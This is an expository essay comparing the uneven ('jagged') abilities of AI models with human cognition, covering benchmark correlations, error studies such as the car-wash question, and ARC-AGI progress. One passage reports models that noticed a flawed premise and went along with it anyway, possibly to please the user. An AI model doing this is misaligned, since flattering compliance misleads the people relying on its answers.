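Krakauer also reports that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. After removing the general component, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method produces negative correlations even when there are no trade-offs. The general component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so once it has gone, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. If those scores have equal variance and an average correlation of c, then:

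variance of their sum = 5 + (20 × c) = 0, so c = −0.25

The 20 is there because each of the ten pairs counts twice. We should therefore expect an average of −0.24 from the arithmetic alone. The differences between pairs are more informative. Contest maths still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests that AI systems, like people, have some narrower abilities below the general factor.

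### Does a test measure the same thing in people and models?

A maths test made up of long word problems mainly measures the maths ability of fluent English speakers, but it also measures the English of pupils still learning the language, so the same score can mean different things in the two groups. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. *Position* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and language models are valid only if the test has this property.

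We can check for it with a simple model of a test score:

score = baseline + (weight × ability) + chance

The weight is how much the score rises with ability, and the baseline is the expected score at a fixed level of ability. Researchers estimate both separately for people and for models. If either clearly differs between the groups, the test doesn't have measurement invariance in the strict sense.

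Questionnaire answers correlate differently in models than in people. Questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the oppositely worded statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite, so their scores mostly reflected how readily they agreed.

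Ability tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing wouldn't earn a model high marks on all of them. But the studies of the general factor in models analysed only models, so they can't show that their benchmarks measure the same thing in people. Strict invariance is also a demanding standard. *GYROval* reports that the human survey behind its own benchmark doesn't meet that standard across different populations.

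The invented models A, B and C also fail measurement invariance if we treat people's general ability as the ability in the formula. Even if the weights are the same in people and models, a model would score lower on everyday plans than a person with the same general ability, because the baseline is lower for models. A weakness that all models share is therefore a failure of measurement invariance. We could rank the three models against each other by general ability, but we couldn't rank them together with people and expect the ranking to predict who would plan a trip better.

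### Inside a single mind

All these correlations compare different individuals and may not describe how abilities work together within one individual. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues tested 101 young adults on nine tasks for about 100 days each. They checked whether a person who did better than usual on one task on a given day also did better than usual on the others.

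The general factor was much weaker within people than between them, especially after the researchers removed gradual improvement from practice. Mental speed then had almost no relation to the general factor (−0.06, compared with 0.27 between people). People also differed in which of their task scores rose and fell together. A strong general factor in a population therefore doesn't show that each mind relies on one general ability, and we can't assume that it shows this for AI models either.

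Researchers can examine a model's internal workings much more directly than a person's. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this with six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. In the human brain, largely separate networks support these four areas.

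For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron, a small processing unit in the model, contributed to the answer:

importance = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and affects the answer. The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same area and 3.0% for tasks in different areas. A computer program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone produced groups that closely matched the four areas.

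The researchers then disrupted the top neurons for one task at a time. This reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same area by an average of 25.9 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points in other areas. The separation was clearest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and less than half a point elsewhere. It was weaker for reasoning about people, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other tasks of that kind and 2.0 points elsewhere.

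Shared vocabulary could also explain the pattern, since problems about people mention feelings and problems about objects mention materials. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that handles such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its results split only between language and everything else. GPT-2 is weaker in many other ways, so this isn't a perfect control, but the pattern in the larger models also remained after the researchers adjusted for similar wording.

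The match with the brain is less certain than the separation within the models. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, and Han and colleagues assigned them to brain networks based on what those networks generally do. Even two tasks from the same area shared only a minority of their most important neurons, so each area is a loose grouping of tasks rather than a single component.

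When Han and colleagues disrupted the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. When they disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Together, these results resemble a double dissociation. If these results hold, the models have separable parts, so damage can remove one ability and spare another, as it did in patients such as J.B.R., who lost his knowledge of animals but kept most of what he knew about objects.

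Separable parts don't rule out a general factor, since people have both. They also don't make a system jagged, because the parts can be about equally good. On these tasks, the six models averaged between 81% and 85% in each of the four areas. Separate parts might let developers improve a model's maths without improving its grasp of everyday situations, which would fit the contingent view, but Han and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison with patients is limited because the chatbots that advised walking to the car wash had no damage.

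## Do people also fail at trivial tasks next to ones they have mastered?

People do, even experts working in their own field. In November 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, made a move that let the computer program Deep Fritz checkmate him immediately. In a 2013 study by the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla in the scans that was 48 times the size of an average growth. All 24 could see it when the researchers showed it to them afterwards.

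An ability profile would show neither failure, because one missed checkmate hardly changes a champion's average. So finding AI failures next to successes isn't enough to show a difference in grain. The AI errors would also have to differ from human ones in how often they occur, whether a hint or more time removes them, whether they recur when the task is repeated, whether the person or system that makes them can recognise them, or whether other people or systems make them too.

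### Four AI errors

The best-documented case is the car-wash question, which spread on social media in February 2026. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test in which Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, asked each model ten times to choose between walking and driving. Five models chose driving, the right answer, every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right.

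Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, learned more about this error by changing the distance. They measured how strongly seven models favoured walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both to a car wash and to a coffee shop. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, and needing the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

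preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − constant

At short distances, six of the seven models recommended walking, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh favoured driving at every distance, but largely because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on school maths problems with irrelevant details added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on problems with such details, and some models did far worse. Melanie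 Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review uses the kiwi problem to illustrate jaggedness.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, casts doubt on that use. Apple had not released its altered problems, so the rerun used new details that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems. Accuracy again fell sharply, but many of the details were not clearly irrelevant. One gave last month's price for an item, which left it unclear which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the details to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Using an AI judge may have removed the details most likely to mislead AI models, although the drop also disappeared when a second, more lenient AI model judged the details.

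Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain everything. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) compares tempting details with descriptive ones that contain the same numbers. The descriptive details lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in the models tested, and the tempting ones by about 10. Descriptive details without numbers made no measurable difference. A stray number can apparently lower a model's accuracy even when nothing in the problem suggests using it.

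Chatbots became famous for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Language models process text in chunks, often whole words or parts of words, so they don't receive the individual letters directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models got "strawberry" right by November 2025 but still made mistakes with made-up or misspelled words. Adding an extra r and a distracting parenthesis was enough to make Gemini answer incorrectly. These examples come from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't provide an error rate.

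In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess endings, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they set up were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. The paper reports that no model could do the task reliably from a single request, but it doesn't give an error rate.

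The leading models from the second half of 2026 now answer the original car-wash question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose driving, though each answered in only one session. Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", so it may have learned a famous example. Other models still get it wrong. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 said walk and 12 said drive. In July, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed less familiar trick questions about half the time. The letter-counting and chess-page tests described here only cover models up to late 2025, so they don't show whether the newest ones still fail.

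### People on the same questions

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the car-wash question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 28.5% said walk. Some probably pressed a button without reading. But random answers are wrong only half the time, so 57% of the people would have had to answer at random for this to explain every wrong answer. The question may therefore be less trivial than it looks.

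People do much better on similar questions when they answer carefully. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something portable. Comparing the answers within a pair shows whether a correct answer depends on the hidden requirement or only on a habit of choosing the cautious option. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the requirement when it applied, but in 18% of answers it wrongly acted as though it applied.

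*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) also compared people with models directly, giving 100 people and nine models 30 well-known riddles and 30 versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

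| Questions | People's wrong answers | Models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Car wash | 28.5% | 80% |
| Riddles with the trick removed | 19.5% | 49.3% |
| Genuine riddles | 49.5% | 15.1% |
| Everyday choices with a hidden requirement | 3.5% | 0 to 20% |
| The same choices without the requirement | 9.8% | 12 to 39% |

The human scores in the last two rows are inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which their human raters agreed. Even so, one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was very slightly better than the raters at telling the two versions apart. The riddle results may be unfair to the models, because none of them had extended reasoning switched on, while people had no time limit.

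There are no human results for the traps that Wu and colleagues built, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The nearest comparison is in *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (2024), where people received ten faulty maths problems without being warned about the faults. They identified the fault 21.33% of the time. Maths problems encourage people to start calculating, so they might do better with the spoon, but we can't assume that nearly everyone would notice the problem.

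Mineault and colleagues discuss a broader measure of how failures are spread, which divides the length of task that a person or model completes 80% of the time by the length they complete 50% of the time. If the risk of error per minute were constant, this ratio would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. It is about 0.2 for recent models and 0.04 for people. So if a model and a group of people both complete half of all 100-minute tasks, the model should complete 80% of 20-minute tasks, while the people should reach 80% only on 4-minute tasks.

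Mineault and colleagues emphasise the other end of the curve, where people keep succeeding at tasks well beyond their 50% point. But the same ratio means people fail more often than models at tasks well short of it. Part of this may come from combining people with different skills, since a group of experts and novices will fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones even if each individual is consistent.

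### Errors that psychologists found in people

Psychologists found some of the best human examples by looking for them, much as researchers now look for AI failures. In one, the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents instead of the correct 5 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

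In 2005, the psychologist Shane Frederick reported results for 3,428 people, mostly students, on this problem and two like it. A third solved none of them and 17% solved all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 48% solved all three, so about half of a group who could certainly do the algebra missed at least one. The MIT group's higher scores fit Mitchell's view that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but their mistakes show that the prediction is far from certain.

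Another example is the Moses illusion. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported that most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. Like the questions by Wu and colleagues, this one contains a false assumption and prompts a quick answer.

People also miss changes right in front of them. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a researcher asked pedestrians for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different man took the researcher's place. Eight of the 15 pedestrians did not notice the switch.

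Visual illusions are even more persistent. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits (1966) found that American adults typically needed one line to be about 20% longer before the two looked equal. San foragers in southern Africa hardly saw the illusion.

Some pictures fool both people and computers. Researchers can make tiny changes to an image that cause a computer to mistake, say, a vase for a cat. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google found in 2018 that such changes also swayed people who saw the picture for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that even without a time limit, people choosing which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The resemblance is limited, because the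 same changes can make a computer almost certain of the wrong answer.

### Hints and extra time

Hints often remove the car-wash error. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question correctly in none of 20 trials, but was right in 85% when it had to set out the situation and the task first. Telling it the car's model and where it was parked raised accuracy to only 30%. The useful step was making Claude state the goal, and a friend might suggest the same to a person.

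Wu and colleagues found something similar when they went back to cases in which four models had noticed a trap and complied anyway. When they pointed out the problem or asked about the relevant fact on its own, each model corrected more than 90% of its answers. The models mostly had the knowledge but had not used it, just as people who fall for the Moses illusion know about Noah.

Extra time has mixed effects on models. In Opper's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, which works through a problem before answering, was right eight times out of ten, and the ordinary version was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while its Sonar Pro was right four times. In 2024, worked examples did little to reduce the arithmetic error, even when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed a model eight solved versions of the same problem.

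Some human errors are just as persistent. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. Many people kept their first answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But a hint would immediately correct the radiologists' and pedestrians' errors, so the effect of hints doesn't distinguish human errors from AI ones.

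Irrelevant text may distinguish AI models from people more clearly. Busy people make more mistakes, but no human result described here is as extreme as that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from a perfect score to zero when tested inside a long, unrelated prompt. Nobody seems to have asked people the car-wash question after they have read several pages of instructions for another job.

### Repetition and recognition

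Many human slips are rare and irregular. In a 1979 study by the psychologist James Reason, 35 volunteers kept diaries for two weeks and recorded 433 slips in actions they normally performed without trouble, a little under one per person per day. Kramnik would presumably have seen that checkmate on almost any other day.

Thirty-three models made the car-wash error ten times out of ten, so it resembles a visual illusion, which affects a person every time, more than an occasional slip. Comparing a model that always answers "walk" with an expert who slips once in a career would therefore exaggerate the difference. The bat-and-ball problem is a fairer comparison.

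The 15 models whose answers varied are harder to compare with people. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten attempts, close to the 71.5% of people who chose driving. But Opper asked each person only once, so some people might always get it right and others never would. Asking them again would not show whether each person's answers vary, because people remember the question, whereas a model has no memory of its earlier attempts.

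Models can sometimes correct the error when someone points it out. In Opper's *Car wash is 50m away walk. Should I walk or drive?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the other models' arguments, wrote "I was wrong in Round 1" and switched to driving. The switch may reflect a tendency to agree with the majority as much as recognition of the error.

Some failures are stranger because the model states the deciding fact and then ignores it. Wunderlich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.6. With one version of the long prompt, seven of its 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

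Wu and colleagues found many such cases. GLM-5.1 noticed the trap and refused to go along with it in 27.1% of questions, but noticed it and complied anyway in 44.0%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 54.8% and 13.5%. Some of this compliance may be an attempt to please the user, much as people politely answer silly questions. The people who kept their bat-and-ball answers after seeing the arithmetic are a closer human parallel, though a researcher had to show them the contradiction, whereas Sonnet 4.5 produced both halves of its contradiction in a single answer.

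### Errors that others share

Many people make the same mistakes as each other, and so do many models. The usual wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents, and the models that chose walking gave nearly identical reasons, that the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker models failed on largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with the other models'.

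People and AI models may share errors for different reasons. Developers train models on much of the same text, whereas the San results suggest that even a basic visual illusion can depend on where someone lives. In either case, a shared error can therefore come from shared experience and needn't be a fixed feature of all human minds or all AI systems.

### The closest human counterparts

Letter counting perhaps has the closest human parallel. In 1976, the psychologist Alice Healy found that people marking every letter t in a passage missed it especially often in the word "the". She proposed that skilled readers take in common words as units and don't look at each letter. The usual explanation for the models' errors is similar, although a reader can slow down and look at the letters one by one.

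The arithmetic error has a close counterpart in children. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an answer from the two numbers. Adults would presumably do better on this question, but their results on faulty maths problems show that they also calculate before checking whether the problem makes sense.

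The models' trouble with altered riddles resembles an effect that Abraham Luchins described in 1942. People who had practised a long method for measuring water with jars kept using it when a much shorter one would do. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. They also cite work by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, in which models identified a visual illusion when two lines really did have different lengths.

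The car-wash error has a partial counterpart in people. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's poll made the same mistake, and in the Moses illusion people easily overlook a false assumption they could correct. Neither finding closely matches two features of the AI error. Unrelated text can turn a model's perfect score into zero, and a model can write that the car must be at the car wash while advising someone to leave it at home.

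The chess page is the hardest example to match with a human failure. Kramnik overlooked his opponent's checkmate, but he did not set up an impossible position. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, kept producing invalid positions, although its program had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. A human programmer who knew the rules might make that mistake once and would probably then use the library. This is a guess, because Mineault and colleagues didn't give the task to any programmers.

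## Does the unevenness shrink as AI systems improve?

A particular failure can disappear without the whole profile becoming more even. Each of the three invented models in the section on correlations is half a standard deviation better than the last at recalling facts, contest maths and everyday planning. Two more steps of that size would bring everyday planning up to the adult average and probably remove most of the trivial failures, but maths would still be as far ahead of planning as it was at the start. The claim that a failure is temporary is therefore separate from the claim that the unevenness is temporary, and it is much easier to test because researchers have given the same tests to successive generations of models.

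### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The ARC-AGI puzzles have the best records. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, about 1 standard deviation below the average person. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%, 1.5 standard deviations above the average person. Nine later models have exactly the same score, so the test probably no longer distinguishes between good models.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition for systems that run offline rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

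ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The March scores below come from Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
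| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.37% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest of the March scores. Two newer models also scored below 1% that spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In May, someone could reasonably have called these games a deep and lasting weakness.

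Some of the later rise came from changes in how the models took the test. The low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, puzzled OpenAI because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of the problem to memory. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long sessions so that they still fitted in its context window. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions.

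ARC Prize now reports two scores. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in the setup that preserves its reasoning. The 99.95% in the table evidently comes from the second setup. Under the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still very fast. It isn't obvious which setup is fairer, but the one that preserves reasoning seems closer to the conditions human players had, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

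GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions each needed. On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

The AI system still cost more than people did. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games, so it averaged more than $139 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a paid volunteer.

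The gap has closed only for the strongest models. Haiku 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small came out after GPT-6 and still score close to zero, although ARC Prize doesn't list the setup used for each result. Many people use smaller, cheaper models like these, so they can still run into a weakness long after the press has reported it fixed.

### Counting where lines cross

Toner opened an October 2025 talk with a simpler example of AI failure. A year earlier, the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines on a plain background crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old would be able to count the crossings within a year.

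The task belongs to a set of simple visual tests described in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026). Other tasks in the set include identifying the circled letter in a string and judging whether two circles overlap. By early 2026 models had nearly mastered the set as a whole. In comparisons Alibaba published for its Qwen models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.5% and the fairly small Qwen3.5-27B scored 96.9%. These figures combine all the tasks, so the scores for line crossings alone could be higher or lower.

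The same small model scored 44.6% on BabyVision, the test of early visual abilities on which people average 94.1%. Larger models also scored far below people. In Qwen's comparison of leading models from that time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.3% on the 2026 AIME maths contest but 14.2% on BabyVision.

### Targeted fixes and general gains

A targeted fix improves the task it was meant for and perhaps similar ones, while a general gain also improves tasks that nobody had in mind. Both raise the score on the original task, so telling them apart requires results from other tasks.

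Counting line crossings is a small example of a weakness that has been reduced. Researchers found that in two small models, the part that processes images already held enough information to count the crossings with more than 99% accuracy, but the models made mistakes in turning that information into an answer. Presenting the picture differently may help with this kind of fault, and *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* describes a method that searches automatically for better ways to present it. According to Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)*, the method raised accuracy on line crossings from 73% to 90.5%, but accuracy on overlapping shapes, from the same set of tests, rose only from 50.4% to 52.4%. The small gain on shapes suggests that the method did not improve the model's vision in general.

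Fixing a gap can also take elaborate engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, using a compressed open model on a few graphics cards. For the puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another component revises their answers. For the games, the system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to close a known gap, but these components serve puzzles and games, and the scores don't measure how well the underlying model would handle an everyday task such as planning a trip to a car wash.

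In the table, Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are only about 2 percentage points apart on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 70 points apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Different test setups might explain part of this, but a high score on the puzzles was still a poor guide to performance on the games.

There is also good evidence of general gains. In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course in Lausanne each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong, such as requests to write a string of an exact length or draw a dog with five legs. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned these proposals into a 235-question test and ran it on 38 models.

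| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.4% | 83.3% | 70.6% | 84.0% |
| With pictures | 36.0% | 66.9% | 37.8% | 58.7% |

The questions cover a dozen kinds of task, and the paper came out after all four models, so developers probably didn't train on these exact questions. Models that scored higher on an index of ten unrelated tests also tended to score higher on the text questions. Both facts suggest that the models improved broadly. Some weaknesses remained, though. No model correctly answered more than 57% of the questions about counting things in pictures, and letting GPT-5.4 run code lowered its accuracy on text questions by 5 points. Models that lost accuracy this way often wrote correct code but copied the input into it incorrectly.

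A model can also get past a weakness by relying on a strength. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into a compact algebraic notation of its own, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections. Some patients with pure alexia do something a little similar when they learn to read one letter at a time. The models' method works, but it may fail on a task that is hard to put into symbols.

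### Why lists of failures go out of date

People compile lists of AI failures from whatever current models get wrong, and this has several effects that are easy to mistake for facts about AI.

A list of questions that a model got wrong will tend to shrink on retesting even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 90 questions correctly and always fails another 10. Someone who asks each question once will record about 19 failures, 9 from bad luck and 10 from real weaknesses. If the same model then retakes those 19 questions, it will get about 8 of them right.

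Something like this probably happened in Lausanne. GPT-5 was already available when the students wrote their questions, and Santelmo and colleagues later removed the ones that were easy for models. GPT-5 still answered 70.6% of the remaining text questions correctly. The students had mainly tried to write questions that two particular models would get wrong, and another model of equal ability may answer those questions correctly. Later models' scores on such a list therefore overstate progress to some extent.

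The choice of test questions can also hide progress. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) builds a set of about 1,650 questions from those on which no family of models averaged more than half marks. The gap between an old and a new Qwen model was 62% as large on this set as on the full pool. As the paper points out, this is partly due to the selection, which left out any question on which the newer Qwen models had raised their family's average above half.

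Researchers can also keep making new lists of failures as long as models still fail at anything. *SABRE* (2026) generates pictures automatically to expose the weaknesses of vision-language models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 60.3% and 90.0% on five older tests of this sort and 22.3% on the new one. Even when looking at the same models, a reader who sees only the newest list each year will conclude that models always fail at simple things, while one who goes back to the old lists will conclude that every failure gets fixed.

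A more informative measure would be the effort needed to find a new failure. If testers had to try ten ordinary questions to find one failure in 2024 and a thousand in 2026, weak points would be getting rarer, however bad the known ones looked. None of these studies reports such a figure. ARC Prize's plans offer a weaker hint that failures are getting harder to find. Its first three tests used tasks that ordinary people could do and models could not. It is now exploring other ideas, including tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which most people would find very hard.

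### Is the whole profile becoming more even?

There is hardly any direct evidence. The jaggedness index fell between two generations of Gemini, but that result rests on two tasks. Krakauer's finding that the general factor has weakened might point the other way, but it rests on very few models. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) says, without giving data, that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst stays well below human level.

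Coey's claim depends on what counts as the floor. If the floor is the worst result on any task anyone can devise, it will stay near zero until nobody can find a task that AI systems fail, and the gap will grow whenever the best results improve. If the floor is performance on a fixed set of tasks, it has sometimes risen very quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

The index has the opposite bias because it caps extreme z-scores. With a cap of 3, a model with z-scores of 0, 2.5 and 3.5 has an index of 1.31. If the model improves by 3 standard deviations on every task, all three scores reach the cap and the index falls to 0, although the gaps between the uncapped scores are unchanged. That result would be good enough for someone worried about trivial failures, since the model would be far better than people at every task, but it would not show that the model had become more like a person.

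In 2026, individual models still performed very unevenly on tasks they took at about the same time. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June but 3.5% in July on a test that included counting the regions of a drawing.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The most common explanation starts with how developers now train models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to mark the work, as long as a program can check the answers, which is possible for most maths and code. Toner contrasts these with business strategy, whose results may take years to appear, and with arranging a summer of children's camps around friends, reviews and dates. Morris and colleagues also suggest that this kind of training may increase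 jaggedness, while more or different data in the earlier stage of training might reduce it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a program can easily check how often two lines cross, and it could generate endless examples with correct answers. The failure lasted because developers had trained models on other things. The second explanation is therefore that models are good at what their training data happens to contain. Captions rarely mention where lines cross, and few people write down that a car has to be at the car wash. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents are not very good at going beyond what exists on the internet. He suspects they rely too much on remembered knowledge and might do better with less of it.

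Gaps in training would matter less if models could easily apply what they had learned to different tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He described two students of competitive programming, one who becomes superb after practising for 10,000 hours and another who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

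The two ideas fit together in a simple formula. Suppose training improves one skill by some amount, and a fraction t of the gain carries over to a neighbouring skill. Then:

growth of the gap = gain × (1 − t)

If maths improves by 2 standard deviations and half of that carries over to planning, the gap between them grows by 1 standard deviation. If only a tenth carries over, it grows by 1.8. Training therefore makes abilities much more uneven only when developers focus on some abilities over others and little of the improvement carries over to the rest.

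Nobody has measured t for people and models on the same skills. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical successful player, which counts somewhat against Sutskever. But his comparison concerns how much practice lies behind a skill, and Astra had seen far more text before its first game than any person could read. It may learn quickly within a session because its training was so broad.

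### Will the gaps fill in?

Toner argues in her talk that the unevenness may not shrink, at least for a long time. She accepts that AI keeps getting better and may eventually exceed people at most or all things, but suggests that "maybe AI will keep sucking in important ways" on the way there. She compares this to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The box will end up at one temperature, but for a long time it contains swirling patches of hot and cold that affect anything inside it.

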